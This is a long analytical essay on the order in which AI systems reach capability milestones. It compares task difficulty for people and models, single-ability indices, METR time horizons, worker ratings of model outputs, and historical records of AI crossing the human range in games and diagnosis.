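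The pooled result differed from the results for each type of puzzle because people and models found different types hard. Making 24 from four numbers was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model. Finding the shortest path through a maze was the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. Within a type, people and models agreed more, and both took longer on longer mazes, for example. The pooled result therefore supports Moravec, and the separate results support his critics. These findings concern effort more than ability, since the puzzles were small and both people and models could solve them reliably. The measures of effort also differed, with response time used for people and length of reasoning for models.

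Within a type of task, the agreement between difficulty for people and difficulty for models varies a good deal. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 between people's response times and models' reasoning in decisions about offensive posts. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings of 2,000 mathematics problems and their difficulty for 35 models. The results for Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026) fall somewhere in between. Models did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 that all three human attempts had missed.

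*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that process images and text on six tasks. The tasks that were harder for children were broadly the ones that were harder for the models, but the match was only weak for questions within a task. This is the reverse of the puzzle result. Two tasks were large exceptions: the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mentally rotating shapes.

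These exceptions are what one would expect if Moravec were partly right. *CogToM* (2026), a set of tests about understanding other people's thoughts, found another. On most of its tasks, models' accuracy was about the same as the rate at which human experts agreed, but in one cluster the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. The most useful evidence on ordinary work comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the test of operating a computer. Of the tasks that were hard by human standards, 76.3% were also hard for the five agents it covers, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. The easy tasks that were hard for the agents typically needed quick reactions to what was on the screen, or checks that involved more than text. OpenAI's more recent score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra suggests that fewer of these easy tasks are hard for agents now.

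Models are more like each other than like people in which tasks they find difficult. In the puzzle experiment, the three models' difficulty rankings had pooled correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 with one another. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more tentative evidence of this. More than 80% of people found words such as "loll" and "illicit" in its word puzzles, while models missed them 98% of the time. Machines may therefore share an order of difficulty even where it differs from ours.

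### A single ladder

In the simplest order of AI progress, every task would have a fixed difficulty, every AI model would have a single level of general ability, and models would master tasks from easiest to hardest. A forecaster would then know which milestone comes next, and no laboratory could skip one.

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on roughly this assumption. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each value of the index. In a simple form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability.

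Even on a ladder, where a single ability determines success rates, the order of milestones can depend on the required success rate. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, and benchmark B has difficulty 145 and slope 0.3. Models reach 50% on A first, at an ability of 140 compared with 145 for B. But they reach 90% on B first, at about 152 compared with 162 for A.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests how well one number summarises a model's benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half of that variation and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second captured little and was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics,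 and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The post offers two explanations for the dominant first factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the order of milestones would depend on the tasks in the deep world and on developers' priorities in the contingent one, where a neglected skill could lag indefinitely. The post takes the Claude factor as weak evidence for the contingent view.

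Correlations between benchmarks don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, which falls only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But its data run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and over that range almost any two benchmarks will correlate highly because newer models generally score higher on both. The correlations are weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

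Another weakness matters more for the order of milestones. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that this kind of analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ, so it misses any ability that every model lacks. The last things that people still do better than any machine are likely to be abilities of this sort.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced a single difficulty scale with 18 scales. Each scale rates how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding other minds, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated 16,108 questions on these scales, and the researchers estimated the ability of 15 models on each one. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should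 fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2.

These profiles predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of tasks fairly well. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method identified the correctly answered one 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds improved in models that write out their intermediate steps. The order in which AI reaches two milestones can therefore change when developers switch from making models larger to making them reason. The reasoning models covered were early ones, such as OpenAI's o1, so the details are out of date.

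People don't fit on the machines' ladder at all. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes an attempt to add human groups to Epoch's scale. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, and no single number can produce both orders. With four axes, leading models stood as follows at the end of August 2026:

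| Axis | Level of the leading models | Projected next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including committees of experts | None left |
| Long tasks as an agent | About that of a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
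| Older question sets | Unknown, as nobody had tested these models on them | None |

On this evidence, AI beat committees of scientists at science questions before it matched an individual expert at puzzles. However, only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of ten runs, the leading models still scored below the average person on puzzles. The researchers also say that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

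### Robots and other physical work

Erdil's boldest forecast is that dexterous manual work will be automated last. In November 2026, Yann LeCun wrote on X that no robot could yet match an untrained eight-year-old. By then, Redwood Research's agents had already done months of easily checked programming with little supervision. This is the order Erdil predicted, although a sceptic's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement.

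Robots' abilities are harder to measure. In March 2025, Erdil wrote that robotics lacked high-quality benchmarks and that existing systems would do very poorly on one. Testing whether a robot is "as good as the median plumber", for example, would require a fixed set of repairs in unfamiliar houses and scores from working plumbers. Demonstration videos, such as one of a robot folding a shirt, don't provide either.

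Machines may also lag at physical skills for reasons other than evolution. Physical practice is slow. A robot that makes one attempt a minute needs almost two years for a million attempts. Software can simulate some physical work, but friction, soft materials and clutter are hard to simulate accurately. Physical skills also leave far less digital data than writing does.

Driving is the most informative case so far, because it relies on the old skills of seeing and reacting but hardly at all on dexterity. The driver only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Narayanan says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, though he gives no figures, while LeCun complained that none can drive in all conditions. If both are right, machines drive better than the typical person on some roads but not on others. Together with the breakthrough in object recognition, this suggests that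 Moravec's claim now applies better to dexterity than to vision. Ajeya Cotra's scheme includes milestones at which AI runs physical production. Forecasting them requires guessing how long dexterity will remain hard for machines, and the sudden progress in vision is a reason not to be very confident in that guess.

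## Long tasks after short ones

People generally expect an AI system to be able to answer a routine email before it can run a month-long research project. Task length is one of the simplest reasons for ordering milestones, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than most of the others, but they disagree about how much it matters.

### Ngo's ladder

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. The table gives some of his examples.

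| Time for the experts | Tasks at that level |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognising an object in a photo, spotting an ungrammatical sentence |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short passage, looking up a fact |
| One hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| One day | Reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
| One month | Writing an operating system, supervising a large project |
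| One year | Almost everything |

Ngo ends his scale at one year because he thinks people can nearly always split longer projects into parts that don't require the full picture. A commenter objected that becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year and seems hard to split up. Ngo also extends the scale to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*, and by superintelligence he usually means a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also made predictions for the end of 2025.

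He gives four main reasons for expecting long tasks to come later. Staying coherent for a long time is hard even for people, although evolution presumably selected for it. The longer a model works on something, the less its situation resembles its training data. Training on long tasks takes more computing power. It also takes more real time, so developers collect fewer examples. An agent can make 1,440 one-minute attempts in a day, but only three eight-hour attempts.

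The point about evolution is the weakest. Another commenter replied that people have been capable of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, so evolution has had little time to improve the kind of long-range planning experts do. If so, our difficulty with long projects is weak evidence of how hard they will be for machines.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that two tasks can take a person equally long and still have little in common. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. By the end he had developed his own set of concepts and could answer new design questions almost instantly. Byrnes thought a language model might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which he counted as a month's work for a person, but would not be able to do a month of original lidar research without new algorithms.

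Ngo agreed that AI won't become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected those abilities to arrive closer together than people would otherwise guess. He also thought Byrnes had made the summary sound too easy. He expected AI to write a passable summary soon, but thought it would be much longer before AI could beat what a median expert can write in a month, because the expert's summary also explores a web of new concepts.

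When METR measures time horizons, it counts something as a single long task only if people could not easily divide it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A passable book summary would probably count as fairly short, since a team could share out the chapters, but the lidar research would still be long.

### When mistakes add up

Another argument for this order is that longer tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the system succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

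If every step of a task has the same chance of going wrong and one mistake fails the whole task, a system that succeeds half the time needs to get 93.3% of steps right in a 10-step task, 99.3% in a 100-step task and 99.93% in a 1,000-step task. A task ten times as long therefore requires an error rate about a tenth as high. Toby Ord's half-life model makes the same assumption, with minutes in place of steps.

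Consistent with this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. Success rates can fall faster than the formula implies if early mistakes make later ones more likely, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) found in experiments with models that answered without reasoning first. When one model, Qwen3, did reason, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

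The compounding model fits repeated runs of the same task less well. METR normally runs an agent on each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. Many of its failures must therefore have come from tasks it could hardly ever do, perhaps because one step was beyond it, rather than from bad luck along the way. This is closer to Byrnes's view than to the compounding model.

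### METR's measurements

*BRIDGE* (2026) credits METR with turning Ngo's idea into something researchers can measure. As of early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the longest of which take a person more than 20 hours. METR hires skilled people to do them, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where nobody has tried or succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

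success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1 and *h* is two hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 9% of the time on 20-hour tasks.

A horizon measures how hard a task is by the time it takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

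| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

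The first five figures come from the table that METR (2026) published in January. METR then found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. In March, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

The corrected figures are still rough. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have *fallen* from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper without its occasional failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of 2025's progress took place.

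The suite also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 that took at least eight hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The figure for Astra comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes both that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to The Information.

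The November update also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is the sort of difference Byrnes had in mind, though the reports don't say how long these tasks took people.

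METR has also compared agents with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement, and below it the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so people were the better choice for larger budgets. The contest had already produced 78 record-breaking improvements, and most of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed.

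### Does the growth speed up?

Soon after proposing his scale, Ngo discussed how fast *t* would grow with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Ngo guessed that it would grow tenfold every year and a half, but called this figure very rough and said he could be persuaded to double or halve it. At that rate, AI would take six or seven years to reach coherence over several days.

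Growth on METR's tasks has been somewhat faster than Ngo guessed. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in roughly three years, a factor of about 274, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Ngo's rate would have given two. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the total is 2.8 orders of magnitude in three and a half years, compared with 2.3 at his rate. But METR's figures cover mostly software tasks at a 50% success rate, while Ngo's guess was about t-AGI, a much more demanding milestone that requires beating most experts at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has measured growth by that standard.

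The multiplier can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at an hour. Some of that increase probably came from crossing the range where difficulty barely changes.

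Kokotajlo expected the length of tasks AI could handle to grow slowly at first and then faster. His median date for AI mastering nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of about 2,000 seconds, or half an hour, was 2026. He thought such a system would need only a little more scaling and tuning to handle much longer tasks. He also thought it could do part of AI research, which would bring 10,000-second tasks within reach in less than a year, and that this would speed up research again.

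The disagreement concerns one of Ngo's reasons for his ladder, the computing power needed to train on long tasks. As Kokotajlo understood them, Ajeya Cotra and others thought that AI would need a great deal of training on long tasks to become able to do them. He put their estimate of the computing power needed for transformative AI at around 10^36 operations. His own estimate was about 10^29, because he expected training on short tasks to transfer to long ones.

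If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a thousandfold in three years, which would take Astra from a working week to roughly 20 working years. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into the same three years. No real system could follow that curve to the end, but following even part of it would bring the later rungs of Ngo's ladder very close together in time.

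METR's January estimates fit Kokotajlo's view, but a single change of pace in 2024 would produce similar numbers. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no faster than January's, although the tasks and the method had changed in between. The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it moved by less than 10% in every reanalysis, even though an error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

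The better evidence for Kokotajlo's feedback effect comes from inside the companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. A lasting doubling of pace should eventually shorten the time between horizon doublings. The public figures don't show that yet, though Kokotajlo warned that his forecast and Ngo's would look much alike until very late.

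### Sixty thousand ratings from workers

METR's tasks are a small and unusual sample of human work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) uses a much broader one. The team started from the occupational tasks in O*NET and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task that included all the information needed to do it. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

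Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote responses of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see them, without knowing that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the response without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the estimates were 25 hours or more.

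Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of responses were at least sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Task length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve of the same general shape as METR's, measuring success in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and found that making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds by 0.27. That would reduce a 60% success rate to 53%, as the log-odds fell from 0.41 to 0.14.

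The table compares that with other ways in which success might fall, starting from 60% each time.

| Relationship between success and length | Success on a task ten times longer |
|---|---|
| Compounding errors (0.6^10) | 0.6% |
| METR's original 2025 data, fitted to each model separately | 13–20% |
| METR's original 2025 data, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues (slope −1.08) | 34% |
| Worker ratings (slope −0.27) | 53% |

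I calculated the second row from Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The re-estimated slope is probably flatter because the estimate combines strong and weak models. Success falls much faster with task length on METR's tasks than in the workers' ratings, though even there it doesn't fall as pure compounding predicts.

Mertens and colleagues call the steep curve "crashing waves" and the flat one "rising tides". With a steep curve, a small improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. With a flat curve, the same improvement slightly raises the success rate on tasks of every length.

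Results also varied by type of work. The table shows eight of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Success rate | Average length of task, in hours | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Office support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
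| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06* |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07* |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06* |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In half of the families, including law, task length had no detectable effect. Repair work had the highest success rate because the study left out purely physical tasks, leaving only the writing and planning that go with it. The models did worst on legal work, which is almost entirely text. Success rates in different families were within about 20 percentage points of one another, much closer than one might expect if the order of automation depended mainly on occupation.

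Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine their parts, which would fit Ngo's point about the cost of training on long tasks.

### A short doubling time from a flat curve

The best models succeeded on 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, but the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizons did.

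Both figures describe the same improvement. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.081, so a model doubles its horizon by raising its log-odds by that amount. At 60% success, this is a gain of only two percentage points. A doubling every 2.7 months means gaining about 0.36 in log-odds a year. With the slope of −1.08 from METR's data, the same yearly gain would double the horizon only about every 11 months. On a perfectly flat curve, any gain would make the horizon infinite. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

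With a flat curve, the horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At a slope of −0.27, the 80% horizon is about 136,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Over the period studied, the best models never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes, but extrapolating the curve gives them a 50% horizon of about 47 hours as early as mid-2024. METR's figure for GPT-4o, released that spring, was about 500 times shorter. Either worker ratings are far more lenient than METR's tests, or the two kinds of task differ greatly.

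### Why the two sets of results differ

The form of the tasks explains the gap better than their subject matter does. METR's agents have to produce something that passes a test, such as a working program, and each fix may reveal a new problem. In the MIT study, the model answers a short prompt with at most 700 words. For a 20-hour programming job, the answer is usually a plan or an explanation rather than the finished software. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap. Computer and mathematical work is the family closest to METR's tasks, but its slope in the workers' ratings was −0.29, almost the same as the average for all work.

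In their model of the curve, Mertens and colleagues assume that the number of dependent steps in a task grows as *T*^γ, where *T* is the task's length, and that the curve gets steeper as γ rises. If γ is near zero, a week-long task has hardly more dependent steps than an hour-long one. This may be true of real office work, where a long report often consists of separate sections. It may also result from how the researchers prepared the tasks. They used GPT-5 to keep only examples that a language model could complete as text from the information given, which removes work that depends on files, software or repeated conversations with other people.

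The ratings may also have been lenient. A rater reading a fluent answer about a 20-hour task can easily miss a mistake that would only show up when somebody used the answer, and long tasks offer more places for such mistakes. Mertens and colleagues think noise from judging only the finished response is unlikely to bias their results much, but I am less sure. Suppose raters accepted 70% of good responses and 40% of bad ones. A true success rate of 90% would then be measured as 67%, and one of 13% as 44%. Mertens and colleagues start their projections from almost exactly these measured rates for six-minute and five-day tasks, so true success could fall much more steeply with task length than measured success does. I invented the acceptance rates, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the ratings can't be pure noise, since newer models scored consistently higher.

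METR found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests judged it. METR's own scores may therefore also be too high, and a careful manager might reject much of the work that the MIT raters accepted.

Errors in the reported durations would also flatten the curve, because a task listed as ten hours might really take two. Nearly all the raters estimated the time after seeing the AI's responses, which might have affected their estimates. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. METR found that 80% of its own researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Raters on an online platform may do worse, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between the slopes.

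OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded on internal research tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the longer tasks are about twice as long, compounding errors would square the success rate, giving 5% in March and 21% in October, well below the estimated rates. Success still fell by roughly 1.5 to 2.3 in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length, which is faster than the workers' ratings fell and close to METR's results for individual models.

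The kind of work affected agents' success more than doubling its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Progress at high reliability may also be slower than it appears on METR's chart. Naam argues that the length of real OpenAI tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

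### One length at a time, or all at once

The two patterns imply that milestones will arrive in different orders, though the difference isn't the one their names suggest. The table assumes that METR's horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and that the workers' ratings keep improving as they did up to 2025.

| Wait between milestones | METR's tasks | Worker-rated text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From a given success rate on one length to the same rate on tasks ten times longer | 12 months | 9 months |
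| From 50% to 80% success on tasks of the same length | 7 to 9 months | Almost 4 years |

The wait for a task ten times longer is about the same in both columns, but under a rising tide each length takes far longer to become reliable. On METR's tasks, agents go from failing half the time to mostly succeeding at a given length before the next tenfold step begins, so they reach the rungs of Ngo's ladder in sequence. On the rated tasks, progress on every length overlaps for years, so there is no point at which AI can do the short tasks dependably and the long ones hardly at all.

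Mertens and colleagues project that, by 2030, the best models will do a sufficient job 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks in their data, and a better-than-average job 78% to 91% of the time. They consider this an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast. On the same trend, the share of superior responses would take about three years to rise from 27% to 60%, which was already the share of sufficient responses. For this kind of work, the time between milestones depends more on the quality and reliability required than on the length of the task.

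Both patterns can appear in one job. Debugging a large program resembles METR's tasks because each step depends on the last and a test shows whether the program works. Drafting a planning memo is more like the tasks that the workers rated. An AI system could therefore go from hour-long to week-long debugging tasks within two years, while its memos, long and short, become acceptable only slightly more often.

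## From the median person to the best: what performance records show

A system can also improve by outperforming more and more people at the same task. The speed of this improvement determines the time between the "median human" and "superhuman" milestones. Machines have gone from beginner to champion in several skills, although the records of their progress cover different ranges of ability.

### Two views of the human range

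Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people overestimate the distance between ordinary and exceptional minds because they only compare people with other people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left-hand end of a long line. Einstein's brain has the same parts as the village idiot's, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, so Yudkowsky thinks the two are very close compared with the range of possible brain designs.

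Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates what this might mean for AI. If machines reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, they might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

That forecast also assumes that engineers can easily get from one mind to another whenever the two have similar designs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, rejects this assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. Fixing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a first car from scratch may need many years to get from the speed of the slowest rocket car to that of the fastest. If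 harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, a less able person has a slightly damaged copy of a very good design, but engineers whose machine performs at the same level don't have such a design to repair.

So similar brains don't show that AI will cross the human range quickly. Large differences between people don't show that it will do so slowly, either, because mutations would produce such differences however easy or hard it was to build a better mind, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out.

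People's performance differs widely. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Chess offers better measurements because players have Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating at 2882. By this formula, a beginner can expect to score one point in about 57 games against an average player, and an average player can expect to score one point in about 2,850 games against the highest-rated player.

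The average chess player is only a third of the way from beginner to the best. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* claims that in many other mental tasks, too, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best.

### Decades in board games

AI Impacts has dated the crossing in several skills.

| Skill | Lower mark | Upper mark | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Higher rating than any person's, 2006 | 49 |
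| Draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Recognising images | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | Better than a practised person, 2015 | 3 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below the average specialist, 1996 | Average specialist, 2016 | 20 |

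The early dates are uncertain. The chess figure comes from a graph by Hans Moravec that gives no source. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia articles that contradict one another. Go programs rarely entered tournaments at first, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses, including some by the developer of a successful Go program.

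The game rows in the table also start from a beginner rather than the median player. For chess, a closer estimate is possible. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the winners of a yearly rating list for chess programs. The list starts in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, slightly above AI Impacts' rating for an average player, and a program surpassed the best people in 2005. Going from average to best therefore took at least 21 years, less than half of the 49 in the table.

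The date when a program passed the best human also depends on the measure. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902 and Kasparov, the top human, was rated 2851. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him in a match.

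Chess programs' improvement slowed only a little after they reached the best human level. They gained about 58 rating points a year from 1984 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020.

Go programs spent almost all of the thirty years in the lower part of the range. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. No program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following March. The professional matches alone would support Yudkowsky's view. IBM's Watson likewise took only two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best of them in 2011.

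Image recognition is the only fast case in the table, and its figures for the median person and the best person are both weak. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its median on five people, including staff, who had five guesses at what was in each picture. They were right on 74% to 89% of pictures, with a median of 81%. The best program scored 71.8% in 2010, 84.7% in 2012 and about 95.5% in 2015. The 2015 score was only just above the 94.9% of a person who had practised on several hundred images. Nobody competes at labelling pictures, so nobody knows what a gifted and trained person would score. If thousands of people trained at it as chess players do, the best human score would probably be higher, and programs would probably have taken longer to reach it.

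Doctors provide a better upper mark, though not an obvious lower one, since an untrained adult can't diagnose eye disease. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that specialists on average catch about 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy patients, which amounts to 50 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. A 1996 program caught 88.4% of cases but raised 165 false alarms per 1,000. A Google system from late 2016 caught 97.5% and raised 66. Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but the two systems are twenty years apart, and the upper mark is the average specialist, not the best one.

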